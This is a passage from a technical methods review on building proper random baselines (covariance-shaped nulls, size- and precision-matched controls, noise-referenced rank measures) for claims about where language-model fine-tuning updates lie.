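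A randomly initialised A that hardly moves also makes the gradient's alignment with S harder to detect. With A frozen, r = k = 16 and d = 4,096, the update has only about 0.8% of its energy in S even when every row of the full gradient lies inside S. This is roughly twice the isotropic chance value, because multiplying by AᵀA scatters those rows over A's random directions. A low input-side overlap for a LoRA update may therefore reflect the initialisation and reveal little about the training data. In some runs, A does move. The GPT-3 adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 described earlier shared their strongest input direction, which could not have happened if their A matrices had been drawn independently and frozen.

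### The covariance-shaped chance value

A covariance-shaped null draws random directions with the same uneven variance as the real ones. Let x be a random vector with mean zero and covariance Σ. Its expected energy is tr(Σ), the sum of the variances in all directions, and its expected energy inside S is tr(PΣ). The chance value is

tr(PΣ) / tr(Σ).

*Anchor PCA* (2026) uses tr(Σ(I − P)) for the energy that a projection misses. If all d directions have the same variance, a projection onto k dimensions captures a fraction k/d of the energy.

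Suppose d = 1,000, with variance 100 in ten directions and variance 1 in the other 990. The total variance is 1,000 + 990 = 1,990, and the top ten directions hold 1,000 of it. A random draw therefore has about 50% of its energy in those ten directions, whereas the isotropic null predicts 1%. A single direction with 50% of its energy there would be about 110 standard deviations above the isotropic null's mean but typical under the shaped null.

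The formula is a ratio of two expectations, which differs slightly from the average of the ratio. Here the ratio averages about 48% over single draws, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The same Σ also gives quite different chance values depending on which object the researcher randomises.

| Comparison in the worked example | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| An isotropic random direction and any ten-dimensional S | 1% |
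| A direction drawn with covariance Σ and the ten high-variance directions | 50% |
| A direction drawn with covariance Σ and ten low-variance directions | 0.5% |
| The span of ten draws and the ten high-variance directions | about 38% |
| The spans of two separate sets of ten draws | about 15% |

The last two values are lower because subspace overlap doesn't depend on the lengths of the draws, so weak draws count as much as strong ones. A shaped null can also lower the chance value, as in the third row. An update with 0.8% of its energy in ten low-variance directions is below the isotropic chance value but 1.6 times the covariance-shaped one.

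The participation ratio summarises how uneven Σ is. It is the effective number of directions from the previous section, computed from variances instead of energies. Here it is 1,990² / (10 × 100² + 990), or about 39, compared with 1,000 if all directions had equal variance. The typical cosine between two independent draws is about one over the square root of this ratio, 1/√39 = 0.16, which is five times the isotropic value of 0.03.

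The same reasoning gives a chance value for gradients. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the inputs and to one another, the cross terms cancel, and the expected share of G's energy in an input-side S is tr(PM)/tr(M), where M is the average of aaᵀ. So even if the errors were pure noise, the gradient would tend to have more energy in directions where the inputs vary more.

The gradient contains the raw inputs, so M is their covariance plus a term for their mean μ: M = Σ + μμᵀ. When μ is large, it acts as another high-variance direction, and most updates will have a component along it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured what LoRA updates add to each layer's output, for nine behaviours and 18 models. The part common to all inputs, ΔW applied to the mean input, held 89% of the energy on average. For updates without the rank constraint, the median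 was 98%. If S contains μ, fine-tunes with nothing else in common may all overlap with S.

### How uneven language models are

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the activations of randomly chosen words in three early language models. In an isotropic space, their average cosine similarity would be zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words are on average, so Ethayarajh subtracted a separate baseline for each layer.

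A high average cosine can come from a long mean vector or from a few directions with very high variance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five coordinates dominated the cosines in the later layers of four transformer models. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation largely corrected the problem. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero showed that they did not dominate the model's predictions.

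Recent models show why the two sources need separate measurements. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 base models and found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers they examined most closely. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both reached 0.99, but after centring, covering 98% of the variance took 3,477 principal components in OPT and two in Qwen.

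Much of this concentration comes from massive activations, which are a few enormous values at particular coordinates and tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*) found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the centred variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

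The choice of tokens may also explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports much less extreme results for Llama-3-8B. That model's largest activations were only 30 to 40, and covering half the variance took hundreds of components, while Qwen2.5-1.5B had activations of about 8,000 and needed one or two. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled every activation to unit length, which limits the influence of huge ones, and still found 40% to 90% of the variability in 30 components across six models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) also found an effect of depth, with the participation ratio dipping in the middle layers of all eight models tested.

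These figures mostly describe the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. In most current models, a normalisation step rescales that vector before the attention and MLP matrices receive it, so one token with a huge activation vector no longer outweighs all the others. A null for a particular matrix's update needs the covariance of that matrix's own inputs. Using a figure of 99.9% from the residual stream instead could badly overstate the chance value.

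Weights are uneven too. Altaf compared stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate, with its value for Gaussian noise. As a fraction of the maximum, stable rank was 0.44 for noise, 0.18 for the pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.10 for a fine-tuning update. The same work accidentally showed that a weight difference can fall well below the noise value without being a fine-tuning update. A released fine-tuned checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main released version of its supposed base model, so subtracting one from the other did not give a fine-tuning update. The difference still had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the true update and far below the 0.336 of noise.

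### Building the null

To draw from a covariance-shaped null, a researcher collects activations, subtracts their mean and computes their covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers by a square root of Σ gives a random vector with covariance Σ, and k such vectors span a random subspace. Estimating Σ takes many more tokens than the activations have dimensions. Massive activations can dominate the result, so it helps to compute the chance value both with and without the first token.

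Centring prevents a large mean from being counted as variance, so for claims about how activations vary, the researcher should centre both the real data and the random draws. Gradients contain the mean, so for claims about updates, the researcher should either use M to compute the chance value or project μ out of the update, S and the null, and test what remains.

Another method is to choose k vectors at random from the real singular vectors or principal components. If the choice is uniform from a complete basis, the mean share of the update's energy they hold is still k/d, and only the spread changes. For an update with the same spectrum as Σ in the worked example, ten of its directions chosen at random hold 1% of its energy on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for isotropic subspaces. To raise the mean, the choice must favour strong directions,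 for example by picking each with a probability proportional to its variance.

A null built from real vectors avoids the Gaussian assumption by keeping the vectors and breaking only the relationship being tested. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) treats a cosine below −0.1 between the contributions of adjacent layers as a correction. To estimate how often this happens by chance, it pairs one layer's contribution for one token with the next layer's contribution for a different token. The cosines of these mismatched pairs have a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the isotropic value for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, compared with more than six under the isotropic null.

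Neuroscientists were using covariance-shaped subspaces a decade ago. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the animals prepared and then made reaching movements. They took the top ten principal components of the activity in each phase and asked whether the two sets overlapped. Their alignment index is

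A = tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₀),

where the columns of D are the ten movement components, C is the covariance of the preparatory activity and the σ's are its ten largest eigenvalues. The numerator is the preparatory variance that the movement components capture. The denominator is the most that any ten directions could capture, so the index runs from 0 to 1.

Elsayed and colleagues centred the data and drew 10,000 sets of random subspaces using the covariance of the neural activity at all times in the task. The real index was close to zero and significantly below the random ones in both animals (p < 0.001), so the preparatory and movement subspaces were further apart than expected by chance. An isotropic null would have been the wrong comparison because its random directions capture too little variance. Ten random directions among 127 neurons capture about 8% of the variance, which would have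 made a small index look much less remarkable. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* later applied the index in the same way to recordings and to a network model, and again reported values well below the random ones.

### The errors of sparse autoencoders

A 2024 result on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows how much the choice between these nulls can matter. An SAE approximates an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and the approximation, SAE(x), lies some distance ε from x. Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE approximations and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. As a baseline, Gurnee moved each activation by the same distance ε in an isotropic random direction.

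In the residual stream, the SAE errors changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random perturbations did. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recounts that Gurnee called the errors pathological. The gap suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the model relied on.

The perturbations matched the SAE errors in size but not in how they were distributed across directions. An isotropic perturbation puts most of its energy into directions in which real activations hardly vary, and the later layers may hardly respond to those directions. There is no reason to expect an SAE error to be spread so evenly.

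*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with shaped baselines. Heimersheim and a colleague had earlier drawn random activations with the real mean and covariance and moved the original activation x towards them. That direction, x_random − x, contains −x, so the perturbation partly erases x. Lee and Heimersheim found that including −x made perturbations more damaging on average, so this baseline was unfair in the opposite direction to Gurnee's.

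The replacement perturbation was the difference between two covariance-matched random activations, neither of which was x. A second version used the difference between two real activations from other tokens. Taking the difference cancels the mean in both versions. At the same perturbation length, both versions changed the predictions more than isotropic noise did, and their effects were nearly equal.

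Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's measurements, but most of the gap disappeared against these baselines, and the errors no longer looked unusually harmful for perturbations of their size. In layer 6, errors from SAEs with different numbers of active directions did about as much damage as the covariance-matched perturbations. Results in other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. They also compared average divergences, which can hide differences between individual tokens.

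Matching the covariance does not reproduce everything about an activation, however. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE directions and matched several of their statistical and geometric properties to those of real ones. Real activations sit on plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the output, but the artificial ones did not. SAE errors can also be systematic even when they do no more damage than shaped noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its norm, can be predicted linearly from the activation x.

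Delisle and Tan found that anisotropy also distorts the share of variance explained, the standard score for SAEs. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but the first principal component alone explained about 99.9%. The SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside that component. If the first component holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction.

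The same component could also distort the shaped baseline. Delisle and Tan attribute 97% of GPT-2's activation variance to it, but less than 0.3% of their SAEs' error. Noise matched to the covariance of such activations would therefore point mostly in a direction that contains little of the error. This probably doesn't explain Lee and Heimersheim's result, because their real-activation baseline behaved almost identically to the shaped one. Also, with 128-token texts, only about one random pair in 64 includes a first token. A stricter null for SAE errors would remove the component before computing Σ.

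### When the null contains the effect

A covariance-shaped null can hide the effect it is supposed to test. In the worked example, suppose that the fine-tuning text raises the variance in one weak direction from 1 to 100, and that the update has 5% of its energy there. If Σ is computed from ordinary text, the chance value is 1/1,990, or 0.05%, and the update's share is about 100 times larger. If Σ is computed from the fine-tuning text, the chance value is 100/2,089, or 4.8%, and the update's share barely exceeds it.

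The obvious precaution is to estimate Σ from the model before fine-tuning, on text chosen without regard to the claim. A null can still be useful if its covariance includes the effect, and a result that holds up against it is stronger evidence. Elsayed and colleagues computed their covariance from all times in the task, including both of the phases they were comparing, and the real subspaces were still further apart than the random ones.

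A deeper version of the objection applies even when Σ comes from neutral text. A direction may have high variance because the model uses it heavily, and an update may follow it for the same reason. Dividing by the variance would then remove the mechanism along with the artefact. But the shaped null tests only whether the update favours S beyond S's share of the variance. An overlap that fails this test still exists and can matter for behaviour.

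Variance is a poor guide to what a model uses. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the language of the text in the layers of Qwen3-8B where two components held 98% of the variance. Accuracy fell to chance within those two components but reached 96% to 99% in the remaining directions, which held 2% of the variance.

Reporting both chance values, along with the text used to compute Σ, shows readers how much of an overlap the variance accounts for. In the worked example, the update has 30% of its energy in the top ten directions, which is thirty times the share expected under the isotropic null but well below the 50% expected from Σ. The update could therefore appear to target those directions or to avoid them, depending on which chance value a paper reports.

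## Matching a random control in size, rank, spectrum and precision

A covariance-shaped null changes the directions of a random control, but the control's size can also matter, depending on the measure. Captured energy, subspace overlap and cosines are ratios that don't change if ΔW doubles, so a control for them can have any norm.

Other results do depend on size. The length of a projection, ‖PΔW‖, doubles when ΔW doubles. A small update cannot shift the spectrum of W far, whatever its direction, because each singular value of W + ΔW lies within ‖ΔW‖₂, the update's largest singular value, of the corresponding singular value of W. Size also matters in every intervention that adds an update to a model or removes part of an update. For small updates, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions grows with the square of the update's size.

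### What each match leaves free

The usual control is a Gaussian matrix G scaled to the norm of the update ΔW, G·‖ΔW‖/‖G‖. Researchers can match further properties, but every choice leaves some others unmatched.

| Control | What it shares with the real update | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, scaled over the whole model | Total size | How the change divides among matrices |
| Gaussian, scaled matrix by matrix | Norm of each matrix | Rank, spectrum, directions |
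| Product of two thin random matrices, scaled | Norm and rank | Spectrum, directions |
| Real singular values, random singular vectors | Norm, rank and full spectrum | Directions on both sides |
| Real entries, random signs | Size of the change at every position | Spectrum, directions |
| Gaussian, scaled by its effect on activations | Average change in the layer's output | Norm, spectrum, direction of the output change |

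A control with the same Frobenius norm as the update can still have a very different spectrum. The largest singular value of a 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix is about 1/32 of its norm, while that of a rank-one update equals its norm. A rank-one LoRA update is thus about 32 times stronger in its main direction than a Gaussian control of the same norm. Matching the rank as well does not fully remove the difference. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured stable ranks of only 1 to 2 for adapters of rank 1 and rank 4, whereas a random rank-4 product has a stable rank close to 4.

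A control that keeps the update's singular values but draws new singular vectors at random matches every property of the update's spectrum. For captured energy, it gives the same distribution as the isotropic null, because randomly rotating the update with S fixed is equivalent to randomly rotating S with the update fixed. The control is still useful for interventions and for measures of W.

A random control that matches the update's effect on activations usually doesn't match its norm. In the previous section's worked example, the update has 30% of its energy in the ten directions with variance 100 and the rest in the 990 with variance 1. That update produces an output energy of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1 = 30.7 per unit of energy. An isotropic update produces only 1.99, so it needs almost four times the norm to change the layer's output as much.

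A perturbation's orientation has a large effect even when its size is fixed. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) scales perturbations to the same magnitude and finds that those along the dominant singular directions of W degrade the model far more than those along weaker directions. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) deletes part of a matrix's spectrum and compares the damage with that of random perturbations of the same rank, norm and largest singular value. Another control, which keeps the energy of the deleted part but rotates its orientation, does substantially more damage than the random perturbations, so norm and energy do not determine the outcome.

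A large gap over an equal-norm control can also have a simple cause. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) takes prompts on which a perturbation made a model fail and moves the activations halfway back towards those of the clean prompt. This rescues 51% of failures, against 3% for random moves of the same length. The effect clearly depends on direction, but no other move of that length brings the activation as close to its clean value. The comparison therefore cannot show that the direction matters for any other reason.

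### Random updates as large as the real one

Effective rank is a smooth count of the directions a matrix uses, computed from the entropy of its singular values. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Timber* that post-training leaves the effective rank of W almost unchanged, at about 85% of the maximum, and read this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf reproduced the measurement on two of their model pairs, where post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13% and 0.06%.

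Altaf then added the missing control, random Gaussian updates of the same size as the real ones. In seven pairs of base and instruction-trained models, the real updates had 1% to 13% of the norm of the weights, and neither they nor the random updates changed the effective rank by more than 0.5%. But the random updates, scaled matrix by matrix, ruined Qwen3-0.6B's performance on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

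| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% |
| Base + Gaussian update, two draws | 4.1%, 4.8% |
| Base + real singular values in random directions | 5.8% |
| Instruction-trained (base + real update) | 64.5% |
| Instruction-trained + Gaussian update | 11.9% |

Overlong answers explain part of the collapse. The damaged base models hit the length limit on 29% to 59% of their answers, compared with 5% for the intact model. But among the answers that finished, the damaged models got only 7% to 8% right, compared with 63% for the intact model.

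An unchanged effective rank is therefore compatible with both a useful update and a destructive one, so it cannot be used to judge whether post-training is superficial. The experiment does not show that post-training is deep either. The real updates moved the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones did, so they do have structure, but only this comparison reveals it. The random draw with real singular values also shows that an update's spectrum is not what makes it work. Because that draw randomises the input directions, the output directions and their pairing all at once, it cannot show which of these matters or whether the useful directions lie in some named subspace. The damage test also covers only one model and one task.

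On Wikipedia text, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts) rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with a random update and to 50.1 with the real one. This suggests that the harm from the random updates was not due to a larger change in the model's predictions.

In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured this difference across many released models. Shiromani's "leverage" is the KL divergence caused by a very small step along an update, divided by the average for random steps of the same size. Leverage was about 5 for supervised fine-tuning updates, 388 to 1,508 for reinforcement-learning updates, and 378 to 22,570 for updates from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Almost any post-training update will change the output more than an isotropic control of equal norm, so a larger change is not evidence that the update lies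 in a particular subspace.

Shiromani also used a stricter baseline of copies of each post-training update that kept the size of every change but randomized its sign. Dividing by the effect of these copies instead of isotropic steps lowered the leverage by at most a factor of about four, and usually by less than two. Most of the effect therefore depends on how the changes combine, not on which weights moved furthest.

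Two trained updates also need to be matched in size before they are compared. In Shiromani's controlled runs with the standard losses, leverage fell as the weights moved further from their starting point. When the weights had moved by about 0.1% of their norm, DPO had two to four times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning. In the released models that ratio is in the hundreds, but the supervised updates are also far larger than the DPO updates. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) shrinks finished updates to a common norm and finds that on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student's own text, improves reasoning more than reinforcement learning does.

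An edit that shrinks part of an update needs to be compared with shrinking the whole update uniformly to the same norm. Wu and colleagues propose keeping an update's strong singular directions and weakening the rest. Altaf tested a more drastic version, which halved every component beyond a cutoff set by the stable rank, and compared it with multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 to reach the same norm. The selective edit raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K by 0.6 points (95% interval −0.5 to 1.7), while uniform shrinking raised it by 3.4 (2.4 to 4.5). On a harder science test, both edits lowered accuracy by three to five points. Choosing which directions to shrink gave no benefit on either test. The CSULoRA defence also shrinks part of an update, so it needs the same control.

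### Changes too small to store

Most released language models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. Rounding to the nearest value erases any change smaller than half that gap (half a unit in the last place).

The threshold grows with the weight. A weight near 0.1 has to move by about 0.00024 before its stored value changes, and a weight near 0.001 by about 0.000004. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of one in a million, the small weight needs about four steps in the same direction and the large one about 240.

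Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy (fp32) of the weights, where small changes add up until they are large enough to change the rounded bf16 copy. In one reinforcement-learning run, *AuroraRL* (2026) finds that only 1.27% of the weights that moved in fp32 during a step also changed in bf16. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe the same pattern of dense gradients and sparse stored updates, and find that the learning rate is the main factor in how many weights appear to change.

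Without a higher-precision master copy of the weights, small changes are rounded away and never accumulate. Altaf's first fine-tunes kept the weights in bf16, and 77% to 98% of them never changed. The measured "update" was therefore an artefact of rounding. When Altaf repeated the runs with fp32 weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

Rounding can create an alignment. Shiromani measured how much each update concentrated on the weights to which the model's predictions are most sensitive, in runs with and without a master copy. A ratio of 1 means no concentration. The fp32 runs stayed near 1, but the bf16 runs with low learning rates rose to between 5 and 14 because only small weights could move. A researcher who had only the bf16 runs might have attributed this concentration to fine-tuning itself instead of rounding.

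Released checkpoints also need a check for storage effects. Altaf first counts the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero, which made up 39% of the DPO update and 52% of the reinforcement-learning update of OLMo 2 1B. Both updates are under half a percent of the size of the weights. Altaf then simulates the rounding error of both checkpoints as random noise of up to half the gap between adjacent storable values at each weight. Rounding alone cannot produce a direction stronger than the largest singular value of its error matrix, so that value serves as a floor. In most of the released pairs, 91% to 100% of the update's singular values lay above the floor, but only 13% and 3% did in the two OLMo updates. The simulation overstates the noise for weights that barely moved, because their two rounding errors are nearly equal and cancel.

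A control has to go through the same rounding as the real update. The researcher adds the random matrix to W, rounds the sum to bf16 and subtracts W. Without this step, the control can contain changes that would be lost in storage. In one of Altaf's experiments, bf16 storage erased 88% of a slight rescaling of an update. Rounding also affects the removal of a subspace. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) projects a small subspace out of an update in fp32 and then rounds the weights. The rounding leaves an offset in the opposite direction, and that offset alone reproduces the resulting loss of accuracy. The overlap that remains after a removal should therefore be measured on the stored weights.

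### Do reinforcement-learning updates avoid principal weights?

Zhu and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids the principal directions, but this claim depends partly on which weights appear to change. They rebuild each pretrained matrix from its top k singular directions and label the positions with the largest rebuilt entries as principal weights, up to a fixed fraction of all positions. They count a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.1% of its value, which in bf16 means any change in the stored number. Their overlap is the share of changed positions that are principal, and their baseline is the share of all positions that are principal.

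The measured overlap was below this baseline across layers, while the overlap with the smallest weights was above its own baseline. Lu and colleagues repeated the measurement with k = 128 and half of the weights labelled principal, and compared the overlap with 0.5. It was 0.41 to 0.46 for full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, 0.48 to 0.50 for LoRA, and 0.50 for a method that trains randomly chosen weights.

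Zhu and colleagues use a test for change that adapts to the spacing of bf16 numbers, and they show that a higher learning rate makes most of the apparent sparsity disappear. They conclude that rounding amplifies a real preference but does not cause it, since their training software accumulates changes in fp32. Even with fp32 accumulation, the baseline is unfair because the comparison uses stored bf16 values, in which a large weight has to move further to count as changed, and principal weights tend to be large.

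Their parameter counts allow a rough correction. In a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, principal weights make up 50% of the linear layers, low-magnitude weights 58.6%, and weights that are non-principal, low-magnitude or both 74.0%. So 48% of the principal weights are low-magnitude, compared with 69% of the non-principal weights.

Suppose that training ignores this structure entirely. Let the weights and their true changes be independent Gaussian numbers, with a rounding threshold proportional to the size of the weight. If half of the weights cross the threshold, the probability that a given weight does so equals the fraction of weights larger than it. On average, 71% of the low-magnitude weights and 21% of the rest then appear to change. The overlap with principal weights is

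(0.240 × 0.71 + 0.260 × 0.21) / 0.5 ≈ 0.45,

where 0.240 and 0.260 are the shares of all weights that are principal and, respectively, low-magnitude or not. If only 30% of the weights appear to change, the overlap falls to about 0.42.

The five reinforcement-learning checkpoints of this model changed 46% to 64% of the weights, and those of most larger models changed 20% to 40%. An update with no preference could therefore score 0.42 to 0.47, close to the 0.41 to 0.46 that Lu and colleagues measured in two other models. A score below 0.5 is not evidence of avoidance, but this calculation does not prove that the preference is absent either, because real weights are not Gaussian and the masks differ between models.

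The uniform baseline also works poorly for dense updates. A supervised fine-tune in the same collection changed 97.2% of the weights, so its overlap had to lie between 0.486 and 0.514 regardless of which weights changed. LoRA's scores near 0.5 could have the same explanation if its larger updates push most weights over the threshold.

### Other evidence for the claim

Zhu and colleagues offer several further tests, but weight size complicates most of them. For example, the overlap drops further when they exclude low-magnitude weights from the principal set, but the no-preference model also predicts a steep drop. With half of the weights changed, the remaining principal weights would make up only 11% of the changed positions under that model, although they are 26% of all positions.

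Runs on different data also changed many of the same positions. For the query matrices of one layer, the average Jaccard overlap (the positions changed in both of two runs, divided by those changed in either) was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for independent, uniformly scattered changes. The shared starting weights can explain most of this difference, because the same small weights were more likely to change in every run. A baseline of 0.43 implies that 60% of weights changed, and at that rate the no-preference model gives an overlap of about 0.55. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two reinforcement-learning models were nearly orthogonal in every layer, which is consistent with updates that share positions but not directions.

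In another test, they rotated a layer's value and output matrices without altering what the network computes. After training, the positions of the changed entries overlapped with those from an unrotated run only as much as expected by chance. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry steers the updates, but the overlap would be expected to drop whether or not updates prefer certain directions. Rotation changes which individual entries are small, and it would scatter the entries of an update that had exactly the same effect.

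Their masked training runs are better evidence, because they intervene on which weights can learn. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Weights allowed to train | Share of parameters | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Low-magnitude | 58.6% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74.0% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
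| Random | 74.0% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the non-principal half gave about 1.5 points more than training the principal half, with the same number of parameters. Rounding may also contribute to this gap, because changes to large weights take longer to show up in the bf16 weights the model computes with. The low-magnitude mask did better than the non-principal mask at both times, so weight size could be the more important property, though the low-magnitude mask also had somewhat more parameters.

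The remaining evidence comes from the spectrum of W, which reinforcement learning changed less than supervised fine-tuning did, and from the top singular directions, which it rotated less. These two measures need updates matched in size, because Zhu and colleagues derive bounds on both from the size of the update, whatever its direction. One of their comparisons matches the two models on mathematics performance, but that doesn't guarantee that the updates have equal norms. In OLMo 2, Altaf found that the norm of the supervised update was 9.8% of the norm of the weights, while that of the reinforcement-learning update was 0.3%. A random update of 0.3% would also leave the spectrum almost unchanged.

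A size-matched baseline for changed positions would be easy to build. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses one for a different purpose, to test whether deleting 1,000 selected weights has more effect than deleting random ones. It sorts the weights of each matrix into ten bins by absolute value, then draws as many random weights from each bin as the selected set has in that bin. To apply this to reinforcement learning, one would count the changed weights in each bin, mark the same number at random and record how many of the marked weights are principal. Repeating the draw gives a null distribution that includes the effect of weight size. More bins would be safer, because the rounding threshold also varies within a bin.

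The alternative is to avoid a yes-or-no definition of change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) shows that such a definition can be arbitrary. If a weight must move by more than 1% of the matrix's standard deviation to count as changed, no weight does so in either of its two reinforcement-learning runs. Captured energy, computed from fp32 weights, needs no threshold. Measuring energy, Yang and colleagues found reinforcement-learning steps mostly outside the principal subspaces, though probably less so than random steps would be. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) finds that the updates of full fine-tuning are spread uniformly across the singular spectrum. It also tests an adapter that starts in the weakest singular directions. An off-principal account predicts that reinforcement-learning updates should stay there, but the final update has a sharp spike in the strongest directions.

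## How few dimensions an update or a training path occupies

So far, the reference subspace S has come from outside the update, for example from the pretrained weights or a set of activations. Some papers instead compute S from the update or the training run itself and report how few dimensions it occupies. This guarantees some fit, so k/d is no longer the chance value.

Choosing a subspace from a matrix's own top singular directions guarantees some fit, even when the matrix is pure noise. A fixed 16-dimensional subspace captures 0.39% of the energy of a 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix, while the matrix's own top 16 singular directions capture 1.5%. The top tenth of its directions hold 31% of the energy and the top half hold 89%, so the claim that half of an update's directions hold nearly 90% of its energy would also be true of a square matrix of random numbers.

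### Rank measures against noise

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Real updates almost always have full rank by this strict count, so researchers use softer ones. Altaf compares five of them. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of an m × n update, and let pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² be the share of the update's energy in direction i.

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest.
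- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ.
- The energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy.
- The participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ².
- The stable rank is 1/p₁, the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction.

All five measures ignore the size of the update. Altaf divides each measure by the maximum possible rank, so that matrices of different shapes can be averaged together, and uses the difference between two random initialisations of the same model as noise. The table gives the results for an update from supervised instruction fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

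| Measure, as a share of the maximum rank | Fine-tuning update | Pretrained weights | Noise | Gap between update and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| Energy rank | 54.1% | 59.0% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 53.7% | 75.4% | 49% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 17.8% | 43.6% | 78% |

The update's threshold count is 2% below that of noise, while its stable rank is 78% below. For the smaller model SmolLM2-360M, the gaps are 5% and 93%. Both results are accurate, and they differ because the update has a few strong directions followed by a long tail of weak ones. The threshold count mostly counts the tail, while the stable rank depends only on how the strongest direction compares with the total.

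Three of the measures are Rényi ranks, (Σpᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)). Order α = 0 counts every nonzero direction, α = 2 gives the participation ratio, and the limit of large α gives the stable rank. Raising α lowers the result for any matrix, so only the difference from noise is informative, not the fall from 97% to 10% in the first column. The threshold is also arbitrary, and counting singular values above 10% of the largest instead of 1% widens that difference from 2% to 18%.

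For stable rank, the noise value has a simple formula. An m × n matrix of independent entries with variance 1 has an energy of about mn. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices, the largest one is close to √m + √n. The stable rank of noise is therefore about

mn / (√m + √n)².

For a square matrix this is 25% of the maximum rank, and for the 896 × 4,864 matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B it is 49%. A stable rank of 25% would therefore look like noise in a square matrix but like strong concentration in one of these wide matrices. The formula matches Altaf's random initialisations to within one percentage point for every shape in the model.

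Earlier papers used counting measures to call fine-tuning updates "high rank" or "nearly full-rank", and the 97% would seem to support that description without the 99.6% for comparison. Most of the update's energy is in the tail, so a low stable rank doesn't mean the update is small and targeted either. Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of the top 20 directions can work because the strongest directions stand out, even though they don't contain most of the update.

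### Two unrelated checkpoints

A matrix can have a stable rank far below that of noise without being an update. The difference between the two unrelated OLMo 2 1B checkpoints described earlier, whose weights had a cosine of zero, also had a stable rank far below that of noise. Trained weights are themselves concentrated, and subtracting one set from another preserves much of that concentration.

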